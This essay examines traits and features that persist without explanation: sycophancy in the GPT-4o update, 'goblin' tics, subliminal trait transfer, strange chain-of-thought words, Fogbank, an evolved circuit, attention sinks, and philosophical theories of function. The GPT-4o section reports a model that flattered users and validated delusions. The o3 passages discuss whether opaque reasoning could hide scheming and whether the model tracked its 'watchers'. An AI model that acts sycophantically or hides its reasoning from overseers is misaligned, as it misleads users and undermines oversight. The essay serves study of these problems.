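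Other traits are passenger features, like the red paint on a good hunter's arrows. Training often gives a whole answer one score, then makes every word in it more or less likely accordingly. Suppose a model writes eight answers to a problem and two are right. By the formula for advantage given earlier, each right answer counts for about +1.73 and each wrong one for about −0.58. If an odd word appears in one right answer and one wrong one, its total is about +1.15, so training makes it more likely even though it contributed nothing. Over many problems, such coincidences should cancel out, unless the word tends to appear alongside good reasoning. Biddulph's *Vestigial reasoning in RL* calls such passengers in a model's reasoning "vestigial".

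Models can also inherit traits, because developers often train a new model on text that an older one wrote. The new model learns the older one's habits along with its skills, even if nothing rewards those habits any longer. A trait that began as a by-product of training can persist in later models this way.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, on 24 and 25 April 2025. The updated model was sycophantic. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

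OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the company updates its models. Engineers test many small changes separately and then combine them in one model. They train it with several reward signals, which score things like correctness, safety and whether users like the answer. The April update changed how the model used memory and fresh data, and added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

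An invented example shows how harmless changes can add up. Suppose a candid answer scores 8 on the main reward signal and 5 on user ratings, while a flattering one scores 6 and 9. The total depends on how much weight user ratings get:

| Weight of user ratings | Candid answer | Flattering answer |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 7.4 | 6.6 |
| 30% | 7.1 | 6.9 |
| 40% | 6.8 | 7.2 |

If two changes each raise the weight from 20% to 30% on their own, an engineer who tests them separately will see the candid answer win both times, even though the flattering answer wins when the changes are combined.

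OpenAI's tests on fixed sets of questions generally looked good, as did its A/B test, which gave the new version to a small group of users and compared the results. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but none of the tests required for release measured sycophancy, and OpenAI released the model. By Sunday 27 April the sycophancy was clear. That night the company changed the model's standing instructions, and on Monday it began restoring an earlier version, which took about 24 hours.

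Khaleej Times' *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a reprint of a New York Times report, says OpenAI tested several candidates for a ChatGPT update. Four employees said users preferred the answers of one called "HH" and were more likely to come back to it daily. The Decoder's *OpenAI's drive to make ChatGPT more agreeable left it validating user delusions*, a summary of the same report, says the team responsible for the model's tone found HH too sycophantic and warned against releasing it. In OpenAI's milder account, nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy in hands-on testing, and some testers were more worried about tone and style. If the newspaper is right, at least some staff had correctly identified the trait before release, but the company relied on the data about user preferences and daily return instead.

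HH did work in the sense that it pleased the people who scored it. But people who click thumbs-up have usually just read the answer and can't yet know whether the advice was good. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI admitted that it had focused too much on short-term feedback, which produced answers that were "overly supportive but disingenuous". Selection improved what people measured, which wasn't necessarily what they needed, as with the potters who copy the shiniest glaze.

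OpenAI's explanation is plausible, but the company called it an early assessment and didn't report an ablation. Removing one change at a time might not have settled the question if several changes together caused the sycophancy. The Decoder reports that the restored version also had problems with sycophancy, so the update probably strengthened an existing trait.

### Why ChatGPT talked about goblins

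After OpenAI launched GPT-5.1 in November 2025, users complained that it was oddly familiar in conversation. The company checked the model for verbal tics, and a safety researcher who had come across "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked to have them included. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that "goblin" had become 175% more common in ChatGPT's answers and "gremlin" 52% more common. This didn't seem alarming until GPT-5.4, when both OpenAI and its users noticed a much bigger rise.

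At the time, ChatGPT users could choose among several personalities, including Nerdy, which was instructed to use playful language. Nerdy produced only 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of goblins. Nerdy responses therefore averaged about 78 times as many goblin mentions as other responses. OpenAI reasoned that if the model had simply picked up an internet trend, the mentions would have been less concentrated in one personality.

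The company then took answers the model had written during training and compared those that mentioned goblins or gremlins with other answers to the same task. The reward signal for the Nerdy style gave higher scores to the answers with creatures in 76.2% of the datasets. So the reward probably encouraged goblins, but we can't tell from this comparison whether it responded to the creatures themselves. Playful answers may have scored well for other reasons and also happened to contain more goblins. Someone could test this by replacing only the word "goblin" with a duller one and scoring the answers again.

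The Nerdy reward applied only when the model had the Nerdy instructions, but during training, mentions of goblins rose by nearly the same proportion without them. OpenAI thinks a loop then made things worse:

1. Training rewards a playful style.
2. Some of the rewarded answers mention goblins.
3. The model mentions goblins more often in its new answers.
4. Engineers use some of these answers for fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate examples.
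5. The fine-tuned model mentions goblins more readily still.

Imitation alone would tend to keep the goblins about as common as they already are. The loop can increase them only if the reward, or the way engineers choose examples for fine-tuning, favours answers that contain them.

OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, and goblins became rarer in GPT-5.4's answers. It also removed the reward signal responsible for the habit and filtered creature words out of its training data. But GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause. Its fine-tuning data contained many mentions of goblins and gremlins, and suspiciously many of raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons. GPT-5.5 never offered the Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4 had. As a stopgap, OpenAI added an instruction to Codex, its coding tool. Engadget's *ChatGPT developed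 a goblin obsession after OpenAI tried to make it nerdy* quotes the instruction, which tells the model never to mention such creatures unless "absolutely and unambiguously relevant".

The models' mentions of goblins are now fairly well explained. The concentration in Nerdy responses, the reward scores, the parallel rise without the Nerdy instructions and the contents of the fine-tuning data are all consistent with the same explanation. But OpenAI hasn't explained why a reward for nerdiness would favour goblins.

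### Inheriting traits without the words

Engineers can search training data for "goblin", but many traits have no single word to search for. Forethought's *Stickiness in AI Behavioral Design* considers whether models could inherit goals and values by training on the answers and reasoning of older models. One objection is that developers select most of these texts because they lead to success at a task, so the texts should pass on skills and little else. Forethought replies that, in experiments, models have passed on goals through written reasoning even after researchers tried to filter those goals out.

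Earlier researchers had found that a model trained on number sequences from another model can acquire that model's traits, a phenomenon called subliminal learning. In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, Kim and Choi (2026) tested whether a trait can pass from one model to another through scores alone. They gave a judge model a favourite animal, in some cases just by telling it that it loved elephants. The judge then scored lists of numbers or made-up words written by small models in training, which never saw anything the judge wrote.

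Kim and Choi ran the experiment in pairs, with the two judges in each pair preferring different animals. In 17 of the 46 usable versions, the trained model's preferences clearly moved towards its own judge's animal. The effect disappeared when they removed only the part of the reward on which the two judges differed, so the judges' preferences were the cause. The effects were small, though, typically changing the relative probability of the two animals' names by several percent. In several versions, the model's choice of animal when asked didn't detectably change. They found no transfer when the judge belonged to a different family of models.

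Small effects on small models don't show that this matters much in commercial training. But developers often use language models as judges, and a word filter can't detect a preference that spreads through their judgments. Kim and Choi also found that judges that preferred undesirable answers, such as rude ones, could pass on some of that preference.

### Odd words in written reasoning

Reasoning models write out their working before they answer. In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, which studies deceptive behaviour in AI, published samples of working by OpenAI's o3 model that contained strange, recurring words. *Towards a Typology of Strange LLM Chains-of-Thought* (1a3orn, 2025) quotes one passage: "But vantage illusions parted illusions overshadow illusions illusions marinade." Marius Hobbhahn, Apollo's chief executive, read out a similar sample in an interview with 80,000 Hours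 and asked whether anyone could tell from it if the model had been scheming.

In the discussion of *The unintelligibility is ours*, an essay about such reasoning, one participant points out that o3 used "overshadow" up to 60,000 times as often as it appears in ordinary web text. Odd words like this were also more common when the model answered hard science questions than in tests of whether it would scheme. This counts against the idea that the model used them to hide bad intentions, since it had no obvious reason to hide anything when answering science questions.

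Some of the words have a meaning researchers can work out. OpenAI's *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026) followed a version of o3 through its training in problem solving. The model rarely used the words "watchers", "scoreboard" and "aggregator" early on, but later it used them more, and increasingly to refer to whoever or whatever might be checking its work. Other words are harder to interpret. Bronson Schoen of Apollo, who has read a great deal of this reasoning, said in The Cognitive Revolution's *RL's a Hell of a Drug* that their meanings shift with the context. His best guess is that they are a kind of shorthand, like notes people write to themselves.

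The long repetitions seem to have a separate origin. Schoen, who worked on the 2025 study, later reported that strings like "disclaim disclaim illusions" came almost entirely from o3's safety training, which followed the training that taught it to solve problems. The earlier training had changed what some words meant but had not produced the repetitions.

Later OpenAI models may have inherited this vocabulary from o3. Participants in the same discussion note that words like "marinade" and "illusions" also appear in the reasoning of GPT-5 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, and suspect that OpenAI trained these models partly on o3's reasoning. The models could instead share these words because they started from the same base model, and nothing in the discussion rules this out.

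Anthropic reports that during long attempts at a few training tasks, the reasoning of its models Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 filled with invented jargon, unusual punctuation and emojis (quoted in Belshaw, *Can LLMs invent a "private language"?*). The reasoning typically returned to normal language shortly before the model used a tool or replied to a person.

### Do the odd words help?

1a3orn lists six possible causes of strange reasoning in AI models, including a more efficient private language, accidental by-products, and filler that helps a model move on when it is stuck. Deleting the strange words could help distinguish the first two. It should reduce the model's performance a lot if the model is thinking in a private language, but little or not at all if the words are by-products.

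*On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* (Sullivan and Koller, 2026) cites a 2025 study by Jose in which removing the unreadable parts of models' reasoning considerably reduced performance. Jose had warned, in a comment on 1a3orn's article, that this kind of test is hard to interpret, since a model may do worse simply because its reasoning lacks the words it normally uses. Cutting a component out of a trained network raises the same problem, because the other parts have adjusted to it. The drop in performance therefore doesn't necessarily show that the models reason in a private language.

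Meaningless words can also be useful. A model does a round of calculation for every word it reads or writes, so extra words let it do more calculation before it answers. In *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought*, Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda (2026) added the same irrelevant filler to every question, so the filler couldn't contain information about the answer. Some fillers improved accuracy, but which ones did varied by model. A word like "marinade" might therefore help o3 without standing for any thought.

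Researchers have more directly tested a milder oddity, switching between Chinese and English. Li, Xin and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Language Mixing on Bilingual LLM Reasoning*, studied QwQ-32B-Preview, which mixed languages in 77.4% of its answers to mathematics problems in Chinese. When they blocked it from writing English words, its accuracy on the MATH-500 benchmark fell by 5.6 points. But on questions from the Chinese college entrance exam, it did better when they kept it to Chinese. Mixing languages seems to help the model in general, though the model sometimes does it where it hurts accuracy. We can infer little about "marinade" from this, because an English technical term in a Chinese sentence still means something.

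Sullivan and Koller approached the question from the other side and asked what would stop a model's language from drifting. When a reward depends only on the final answer, training tries to increase

P(right answer) = sum over every possible working of P(working) × P(right answer given that working)

When training rewards a model only for reaching the right answer, any working that leads there counts equally, whether or not a person could read it. Researchers proved that this kind of training sets no upper limit on how far a model can drift from human language, while training a model to imitate written examples does set a limit.

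They then trained three small models on school mathematics in both ways. To measure readability, they showed other models part of the working without the question and had them guess the answer it was leading to.

| Model | Accuracy before training | Accuracy after reward training | Readability, compared with imitation training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 8% | 23% | −0.24 |
| Gemma | 3% | 12% | −0.17 |
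| Qwen | 61% | 79% | +0.02 |

Only the output of Llama and Gemma became harder to read. Those two models could hardly do the problems at first, while Qwen mostly had to learn to stop writing after its answer. Sullivan and Koller conclude that language drifts when a model has to discover new ways of solving problems. The language also drifted in different directions in separate runs of Llama and Gemma, which suggests that much of it is arbitrary. The evidence comes from three models and one dataset, so this explanation is a promising hypothesis more than an established result.

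They also proved that any fixed limit on drift lowers the reward a model can get. Their measure of drift covers the answer as well as the working, so the proof doesn't show that readable reasoning makes models worse. To get the highest possible reward, a model must be completely certain of the right answer, and that counts as infinite drift if people sometimes give other answers. The proof would hold even if the model's working stayed the same. Sullivan and Koller accept this, but argue that if human-like mistakes in the working led to right answers, the words would no longer mean what they used to.

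Some evidence also supports the passenger explanation. A comment on 1a3orn's article quotes a Meta report on a code-writing model. Gibberish usually earned lower rewards and became rarer early in training, but it could increase later if a few answers containing it happened to succeed.

Researchers can explain why nothing prevented o3's vocabulary from becoming strange, but not why o3 came to use "illusions" and "marinade" in particular, or how much those words help. Participants in the discussion of *The unintelligibility is ours* also disagree about whether o3 is typical. One finds the reasoning of nearly every other company's models much closer to ordinary English, which would mean that rewarding final answers isn't enough to produce such strange language. Schoen replies that those companies may have trained their models' reasoning to be readable. The companies mostly don't disclose this,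 so outsiders can't tell who is right.

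## What happens when an unexplained feature is removed or moved?

Sometimes people learn that a feature mattered only after they lose it. Cassava crippled people when hungry farmers shortened its treatment, and maize caused pellagra where cooks didn't treat it with alkali. Engineers have had similar surprises with weapons, electronics and language models. In some of these cases, they later worked out what the missing feature did.

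### Fogbank

Fogbank is the code name of a secret material in several American nuclear warheads, including the W76, which the US Navy carries on submarines. The Y-12 plant in Tennessee made Fogbank until 1989, and the government later dismantled the production facilities except for a small pilot plant. In 2000 the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which maintains the warheads, began a programme to refurbish the W76 and needed more Fogbank.

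According to GAO's *Nuclear Weapons* (2009), a report by Congress's auditors, the NNSA had kept few records of how it made Fogbank, and almost all the staff who knew had left. The agency considered a material that was easier to make but rejected it, partly because it had made Fogbank before. Its own review of an earlier warhead programme had warned that "we did it before so we can do it again" is often wrong.

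The new plant opened about a year late. In March 2007 the NNSA found problems with its final batches of Fogbank, and an emergency effort called "Code Blue" failed to fix them in time. The first refurbished warhead was delayed from September 2007 to September 2008. GAO put the extra cost at $69 million: $22 million to solve the production problems, $23 million to develop an alternative material, and $24 million to keep the assembly plant on standby.

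The War Zone's *Fogbank Is Mysterious Material Used In Nukes* summarizes a 2009 article in which Los Alamos National Laboratory explained the failure. The new Fogbank was too pure because the new purification process removed an impurity that the old one had left in. The impurity slightly changed the material's structure, and a later production step depended on that change, though nobody had ever documented or controlled it. Once the engineers understood this, they worked out how much of the impurity they needed and added it in a separate step.

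In answers reprinted in the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *NNSA FAQ on FOGBANK* (2009), the NNSA says it never lost the recipe. It blames the normal difficulties of starting up a complex process, made worse by retirements. This contradicts GAO, but the Los Alamos explanation makes the disagreement less important. The NNSA could have kept the whole recipe and still failed, because the original makers didn't know the impurity mattered and so had no reason to write it down.

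The impurity was only partly to blame for the $69 million. GAO mainly criticized the agency's management, and pointed out that the plant's one-year delay almost exactly matched the warhead's delay. With another year of test runs, the engineers might have found the problem before anyone was waiting for the material.

### A circuit that depended on its chip

Fogbank's makers came to depend on an impurity by accident. Such accidents are even more likely when a computer designs something by trial and error, because the computer keeps whatever works. *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics* (Thompson, 1997) describes a circuit designed this way that could distinguish a 1 kHz tone from a 10 kHz one.

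He used a chip made of small cells whose functions and connections can be set by software, and gave the computer a 10 × 10 corner of it. A string of 1,800 binary digits described each design. The computer began with 50 random designs, loaded each onto the real chip, played it ten half-second tones and gave it a score that was roughly

|average output voltage for 1 kHz − average output voltage for 10 kHz|

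It copied the best design unchanged into the next generation and made 49 more by combining and randomly altering the better ones. None of the first 50 designs could do the task at all. By about generation 4,100, the best one did it without visible errors. The run of 5,000 generations took two to three weeks.

The result was surprising because the circuit had no clock. Each cell reacted in less than 5 nanoseconds, while one cycle of the slower tone lasted a million.

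Thompson then fixed the output of one cell after another at a constant value, and left it fixed if the circuit still worked. Only 32 of the 100 cells mattered. The circuit worked less well when he fixed some of these, even though they had no connection through which they could affect the output. An engineer simplifying the circuit from its wiring diagram would have removed them. Fixing one such cell caused only a few stray pulses or a short delay. Fixing another caused severe damage, even though that cell's output wasn't connected to anything.

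Engineers who later probed the circuit found that these cells lay on or beside the paths of timing-critical signals and probably altered the delays slightly. They could explain how most of the circuit turned a small difference in timing into a steady output, but they never identified the physical effect that measured the tones. Neither a computer simulation of the circuit nor a copy they built from separate chips worked.

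The circuit also did worse when Thompson moved it. Its score fell by about 7% in another corner of the same chip, and its performance dropped on a second chip of the same model. It worked perfectly across the 10-degree temperature range the chip had been through during the experiment. But its output became unsteady when he warmed the chip to 43.0 °C with a light bulb or cooled it to 23.5 °C by opening the laboratory windows.

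These failures were fairly easy to repair. Another of the final 50 designs came within 0.1% of a perfect score in the new corner, and 100 more generations restored perfect performance there. Thompson proposed testing every future design on about ten chips at different temperatures, so that only designs that worked on all of them would survive. This can make a design more reliable without explaining it, but the engineer still has to guess which conditions will vary.

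### Attention sinks in language models

Language models depend on an equally unlikely feature, the first few tokens of whatever they are reading. Each attention head in a Transformer gives every earlier token a weight and mixes information from the tokens in proportion. If x₁ to x_N are the head's scores for N tokens, then

weight of token i = e^(xᵢ) / (e^(x₁) + … + e^(x_N))

This formula, called softmax, makes the weights add up to 1.

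Storing information about every token takes a lot of memory, so engineers tried keeping it for only the most recent tokens. Xiao, Tian and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks*, found that output quality collapsed as soon as the first tokens dropped out. They measured this by perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing among at each step. The table gives their results for Llama-2-13B on a long book.

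| Tokens kept in memory | Perplexity |
|---|---|
| The last 1,024 | 5,158.07 |
| The first 4 and the last 1,020 | 5.40 |
| 4 line breaks in place of the first 4, and the last 1,020 | 5.60 |

The line breaks worked almost as well as the original words, so the model needed something at the start, but what it was made little difference.

Xiao and colleagues attributed this to the softmax formula, which makes a head's attention weights add up to 1 even when no token is relevant. Most of the weight then goes to the first tokens, which act as a sink for unneeded attention because every later token can attend to them. Suppose the first token has a score of 8 and 99 other tokens have scores of 2. The first token gets about 80% of the weight and the others get about 0.2% each. If an engineer deletes the first token, each of the others rises to about 1%, so tokens that had little influence on the head's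 output now count five times as much.

The effect of removing the first tokens varies widely between models. Perplexity rose from 9.59 to 3,359.95 in Llama-2-7B, but only from 12.12 to 17.90 in Falcon-7B. An engineer who had tested only Falcon-7B might have underestimated how much other models depend on those tokens.

Xiao and colleagues used the discovery to get existing models to process texts of 4 million tokens without retraining, by always keeping the first four tokens. They also trained a small model with a meaningless placeholder at the start of every text, and afterwards it needed only the placeholder and the recent tokens. Its engineers then knew exactly which token to keep, but the model was no less dependent on its sink. Without the placeholder, its perplexity was 1,235, compared with 27.87 for an ordinary model of the same size that had lost its first tokens.

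Newer designs remove the need for a sink. One method adds a gate that multiplies each head's output by numbers between 0 and 1, so the output can be reduced when the head has nothing to contribute. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (Rizwan, Salam and Uddin, 2026) cites a 2025 experiment in which gating cut the first token's share of attention from 46.7% to 4.8%. Kimi K3, a Chinese model that can read a million tokens, has such gates in 24 of its 93 layers and uses no softmax attention in the other 69. *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026) reviews other remedies, including changes to the softmax formula and to training.

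The gating results support the original explanation that sinks exist because heads sometimes have nothing to add. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026) reports that gates that depended on what the model was currently processing suppressed sinks with little effect on perplexity, while gates with fixed settings left the sinks in place. We should expect this difference if the explanation is right, since a fixed gate can't turn a head down only when it has nothing to add.

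The explanation is still incomplete. *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2* (Ran-Milo, Ofek and Mendel, 2026) traced the sink in GPT-2-style models to three interacting components, but models that lacked any one of the three still formed sinks. Different models therefore seem to form sinks in different ways. In the tiny models that Rizwan and colleagues trained, with about a million weights each, gating didn't have its published effect, while changing what the models were trained to do removed almost all of the sink. They also found that removing the sink did not by itself make a model use all parts of a long text equally well.

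### Lemons and limes

The engineers in these cases had no theory about the feature they lost, whereas the Royal Navy had an incorrect theory about lemons.

In 1747 the naval surgeon James Lind gave six different treatments to 12 sailors with scurvy, two men to each. The pair who ate oranges and lemons recovered fastest. The navy began issuing lemon juice to its crews in 1795, and scurvy became rare. Many doctors believed the acid was the effective ingredient. In the 1860s the navy replaced Mediterranean lemons with limes from British colonies in the West Indies. The change suited the navy commercially and seemed safe because limes are at least as acidic.

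Vitamin C prevents scurvy, and the lime juice had very little of it. In 1918 Harriette Chick and her colleagues at the Lister Institute in London compared lemon and lime juice in animals. Fresh lime juice gave about a quarter as much protection as fresh lemon juice, and preserved lime juice gave almost none.

The false theory had led the navy to swap a good remedy for a bad one, but for years hardly anyone noticed, because steamships had shortened voyages and most sailors got fresh food before they could fall ill. Scurvy returned on long polar expeditions, notably the British Arctic Expedition of 1875–76, though that case is less clear because the sledging parties mostly travelled without any juice. The failures still made doctors doubt that citrus had ever worked, and many came to blame tainted tinned meat instead.

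Lind's trial had already given some evidence against the acid theory. He gave vinegar to one pair of sailors and dilute sulphuric acid to another, and neither pair recovered as well as the men who ate fruit. Two men per treatment is a very small sample, but the result should have led the navy to test limes on a long voyage before relying on them.

### Intel's "Copy Exactly!" policy

One response is to copy everything. A computer chip goes through hundreds of production steps, and Intel's engineers used to adjust the equipment and settings when they moved a process to another factory. The new factory then often produced fewer working chips, and finding the cause could take a long time. Intel's "Copy Exactly!" policy requires the new factory to match the old one in everything that might affect the process. Engineers may make an exception only if an exact match is physically impossible or a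 change would bring a very large benefit.

They then compare the two factories at several stages, from the materials and machine settings to the finished chips. If the results differ, they look for something they failed to copy. An engineer who later finds an improvement has to get it approved, and all the factories adopt it together.

Intel copies everything for the same reason a cook might follow all ten steps of a recipe without knowing which four matter, but Intel can also compare the new factory with the original, which is still running. The NNSA had nothing to compare its new plant with. Even a policy of exact copying would have let the NNSA reproduce Fogbank only if someone had measured the impurity in the old process, because otherwise engineers wouldn't have known to include it.

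Exact copying also doesn't improve anything. Intel experiments in development factories and then copies the result, so any useless step that survives development gets copied too.

### What understanding adds

In *The Gifts of Athena* (2002), the economic historian Joel Mokyr calls the knowledge of nature that supports a technique its "epistemic base". He argues that people can discover a technique with almost no such base, but will then have trouble improving it, adapting it or fixing it when it fails, so progress soon slows.

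Nicolas Appert worked out how to can food by heating it in sealed containers decades before Louis Pasteur showed that microbes cause decay. Canners could follow the method, but when a batch spoiled they didn't know whether to heat the next one longer, make it hotter or seal it better. In Boston in the 1890s, Samuel Prescott and William Underwood traced the spoilage to bacteria that had survived the heating, and could then work out the times and temperatures needed to kill them.

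The slider experiments with shuffled payments, in which people could improve only through lucky finds, fit Mokyr's claim. If every try is a fresh random draw, the expected number of record-breaking designs in n tries is

1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n ≈ ln n + 0.577

That gives about 7.5 records in a thousand tries and 14.4 in a million, so 999,000 extra tries bring only about seven more improvements.

In real technologies, a small change to a good design usually gives another fairly good design. Violins, for example, kept getting more powerful for two centuries, perhaps without anyone knowing why. Computers can also test far more variants than a workshop could. Mokyr's claim is therefore probably strongest where trials are slow or expensive. Nuclear warheads are an extreme case, because the United States no longer explodes them to see if they work. GAO reports that the Navy preferred the warhead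 material Fogbank to a substitute because Fogbank had a track record in nuclear tests.

Jonathan Zittrain, a legal scholar at Harvard, is more worried about what happens when people combine unexplained things. In essays published in 2019, he used the term "intellectual debt" for what we take on when we use something that works before we know why. This has often happened in medicine. Doctors prescribed aspirin for some 70 years before pharmacologists found its main mechanism. Each drug can be tested separately, but without knowing the mechanisms it is hard to predict which ones will interact badly, and 100 drugs make 4,950 pairs. Zittrain expects machine learning to add to the debt quickly, because its systems give answers without explanations and increasingly use each other's output. A small example was OpenAI's update to GPT-4o, which combined changes that had each looked harmless but together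 made the model sycophantic.

Not knowing why a feature works may never cause problems, so the comparison with debt, which has to be repaid, is a little misleading. Bakers used yeast for thousands of years without microbiology and mostly did fine. Problems come when someone changes the materials, the surroundings or the scale.

### Whether to remove what nobody can explain

In *The Thing* (1929), the English writer G. K. Chesterton imagined a reformer who sees no use for a fence across a road and wants to clear it away. Chesterton advised finding out why the fence is there before removing it. This is sensible for fences, which somebody put up for a reason, but it would not have helped with Fogbank, because nobody had put the impurity there on purpose. A stricter rule, never to remove anything you can't explain, would have protected both the impurity and the lemons.

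But makers who keep whatever seemed to work will collect many passenger features, as the earlier arithmetic showed, and under the strict rule they could never remove them. The rule would also have forbidden some of the most informative experiments in machine learning, such as removing normalization from networks.

A rough calculation is more useful than either rule. Suppose a step costs $200,000 a year, and engineers think there is a 5% chance that dropping it would cause a $69 million failure. The expected loss is about $3.5 million, which the saving would take about 17 years to cover. If a $1 million trial run would reliably reveal the problem first, the saving would cover the cost of the trial in five years. When engineers can restore a software feature within minutes, removing it and watching what happens is often the cheapest way to learn what it does.

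A test of removing or moving a feature has to include the conditions in which the feature matters, and these are hard to choose when nobody knows what it does. Thompson's circuit worked until the room got cold. A language model without its first tokens seems normal until the text is too long for its memory. The navy could have tested its lime juice on many short steamship voyages without seeing a case of scurvy.

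## Does a feature that nobody understands have a function?

Once engineers found out what the impurity in Fogbank did, it became natural to say that its function was to change the material's structure. It seems just as natural to say that the function of resting grated manioc is to remove cyanide, even if the cooks rest it only to get better bread.

This is puzzling if the functions of made things come from people's intentions. A corkscrew is for removing corks because people make and use it for that. But nobody can intend a step to remove a poison they have never heard of. So either the step doesn't have that function, or some functions don't come from intentions.

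The puzzle is about features whose contribution nobody knows, not every feature whose mechanism nobody knows. *The (Alleged) Inherent Normativity of Technological Explanations* (De Ridder, 2006) distinguishes what a thing's function is from how it performs that function. Engineers who add gated layers to a model know what the layers are for, even if they can't say how the layers help.

### Four accounts of function

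Philosophers have proposed four main conditions under which a feature x has the function F:

- Intentionalist accounts: somebody designs, makes or uses x with the intention that it do F.
- Houkes and Vermaas's account: F is part of a plan for using the thing, the people who devised the plan have good grounds for believing that x can do F, and they pass the plan on to users.
- Selected-effects accounts: earlier copies of x did F, and x is there today partly because they did.
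- Causal-role accounts: x can do F, and this ability helps to explain something that a larger system can do.

Intentionalists require little for a feature to have a function. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Artifact* quotes the philosopher Karen Neander, who thought it enough that a designer "believes or hopes" that an artifact will have the desired effect. By this standard, a woman who knocks in a nail with the heel of her shoe immediately gives the heel a new function.

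In *Technical Functions*, Houkes and Vermaas (2010) require more than a designer's hope for a feature to have a function. De Ridder illustrates why with a mad designer who tries to build a spacecraft out of matchsticks. The designer's intention doesn't make the result a spacecraft, because matchsticks could never form one. Houkes and Vermaas are less strict about who counts as a designer. They include Alexander Graham Bell, who developed the telephone to help people who were hard of hearing, the engineers who adapted it for everyone else, and parents who use a telephone to listen in on a sleeping child.

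The selected-effects account comes from biology. *In Defense of Proper Functions* (Millikan 1989) applies it to organs, customs, words and tools. *Functional Analysis and Proper Functions* (Griffiths 1993) gives a stricter version, in which an effect is a function of a trait if we have to mention that effect to explain how recent selection has kept the trait in some things of that type. For artifacts, selection favours whatever makes people more likely to copy a design, which isn't always how well the design works. Beth Preston accepts selected functions but adds a second kind, based on what things currently do. A plate's selected function is to hold food, for example, but it can also function as a saucer under a potted plant.

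That second kind goes back to Cummins (1975), in *Functional Analysis*. His definition always refers to some system s and some ability of that system:

x has the function of doing F in s, relative to an explanation A of what s can do, if x can do F in s and A correctly explains the ability of s partly by the fact that x can do F.

A worker's function on an assembly line is whatever the worker does that we have to mention to explain how the line makes its product. Similarly, if we want to explain how a method makes poisonous roots safe to eat, and resting the roots removes some of the poison, then removing poison is a function of resting. Resting has this function regardless of what anyone thinks about it or why the step is there.

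### Objections and replies

Griffiths argues that intentions can't account for tools that people improve by trial and error. Suppose people try several shapes for a tool and copy one more than the others because it is better balanced. They may never notice the balance, but it is the reason the tool has that shape. In *A Dual-Aspect Theory of Artifact Function*, Artiga gives the example of a totem pole that strengthens a group's identity, although nobody in the group intends it to.

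Intentionalists can reply that the balance is a useful effect and not a function. This is consistent, but they then need another word for an effect that explains why a feature is there. They could say instead that a toolmaker intends every part to improve the tool in whatever way it does. But then any part that helps by accident has a function, even if its help has nothing to do with why anyone included it.

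Houkes and Vermaas's account oddly implies that preventing pellagra by releasing niacin can't have become a function of treating maize with lime before 1937, because until then nobody had good grounds for planning on it. They can answer that they are asking when people are justified in ascribing a function, and that a cook in 1700 had no grounds for ascribing this one. They are right, but we would still like a name for what the lime was doing in 1700.

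New inventions cause trouble for selected-effects accounts. The first zipper had no ancestors, but it was surely for fastening clothes. Amulets are a harder case, since people make them to ward off evil and none has ever done so. Millikan answers that a thing can derive its function from whatever produced it. The function of an intention is to bring about what the person intends, so a can opener made to open cans is for opening cans even if it can't open any. Griffiths says that designers select among alternatives in their heads. He describes an old racing car whose tail was tapered because of a false theory of drag. The tail was for reducing drag, although it did so "only in the mind of its designer".

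Both answers rely on intentions again, which seems fair for deliberate inventions but doesn't help with lucky accidents. If a slip of the knife gave one boat a slightly better curve, that curve had no selected function until somebody copied it. Millikan likewise accepts that if chance assembled an exact duplicate of a living person, its heart would circulate blood but wouldn't have the function of doing so, because it would have no history.

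On Cummins's account, too many things can seem to have functions. A piece of dirt stuck in a pipe may act as a one-way valve, and clouds help to keep soil moist. Cummins replies that talk of functions is worthwhile to the extent that the parts have simpler and different abilities from the whole, so that the way they fit together explains most of what the whole can do. In a case he discusses, the heart's throbbing contributes to the noise of the circulatory system, but that noise is just the sum of smaller noises, so analysing it tells us very little.

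Millikan's objection about broken things is harder to answer. For Cummins, a part has a function only if it can perform it, so a diseased heart that can't pump doesn't have the function of pumping, and we can't say that it fails to perform its function. Cummins could say that it lacks an ability that other hearts have, but this doesn't explain why it ought to be like them. Millikan concludes that Cummins has defined what a thing functions as, not what it is for.

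Cummins's account handles backups well. He points out that your left kidney has the function of removing waste from your blood, even though your right kidney could usually do this alone. By the same reasoning, dropout and weight decay can both have the function of preventing memorization in a network that needs only one of them.

### Selection of a feature and selection for an effect

The red paint on a good hunter's arrows also has a history of copying, so a careless version of the selected-effects account would give it a function. In *The Nature of Selection* (1984), the philosopher Elliott Sober drew the distinction that prevents this. He described a toy containing balls of several sizes, each size a different colour. When a child shakes it, the balls fall through layers with smaller and smaller holes, and only the smallest balls, which are green, reach the bottom. Sober called this selection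 *of* green balls but selection *for* small size.

We can see the same thing with arrows. Suppose that a hunter with long arrows brings home 12 animals a season and one with short arrows brings home eight, whatever the colour:

| | Red arrows | Plain arrows |
|---|---|---|
| Long arrows | 40 hunters, 12 animals each | 10 hunters, 12 animals each |
| Short arrows | 10 hunters, 8 animals each | 40 hunters, 8 animals each |

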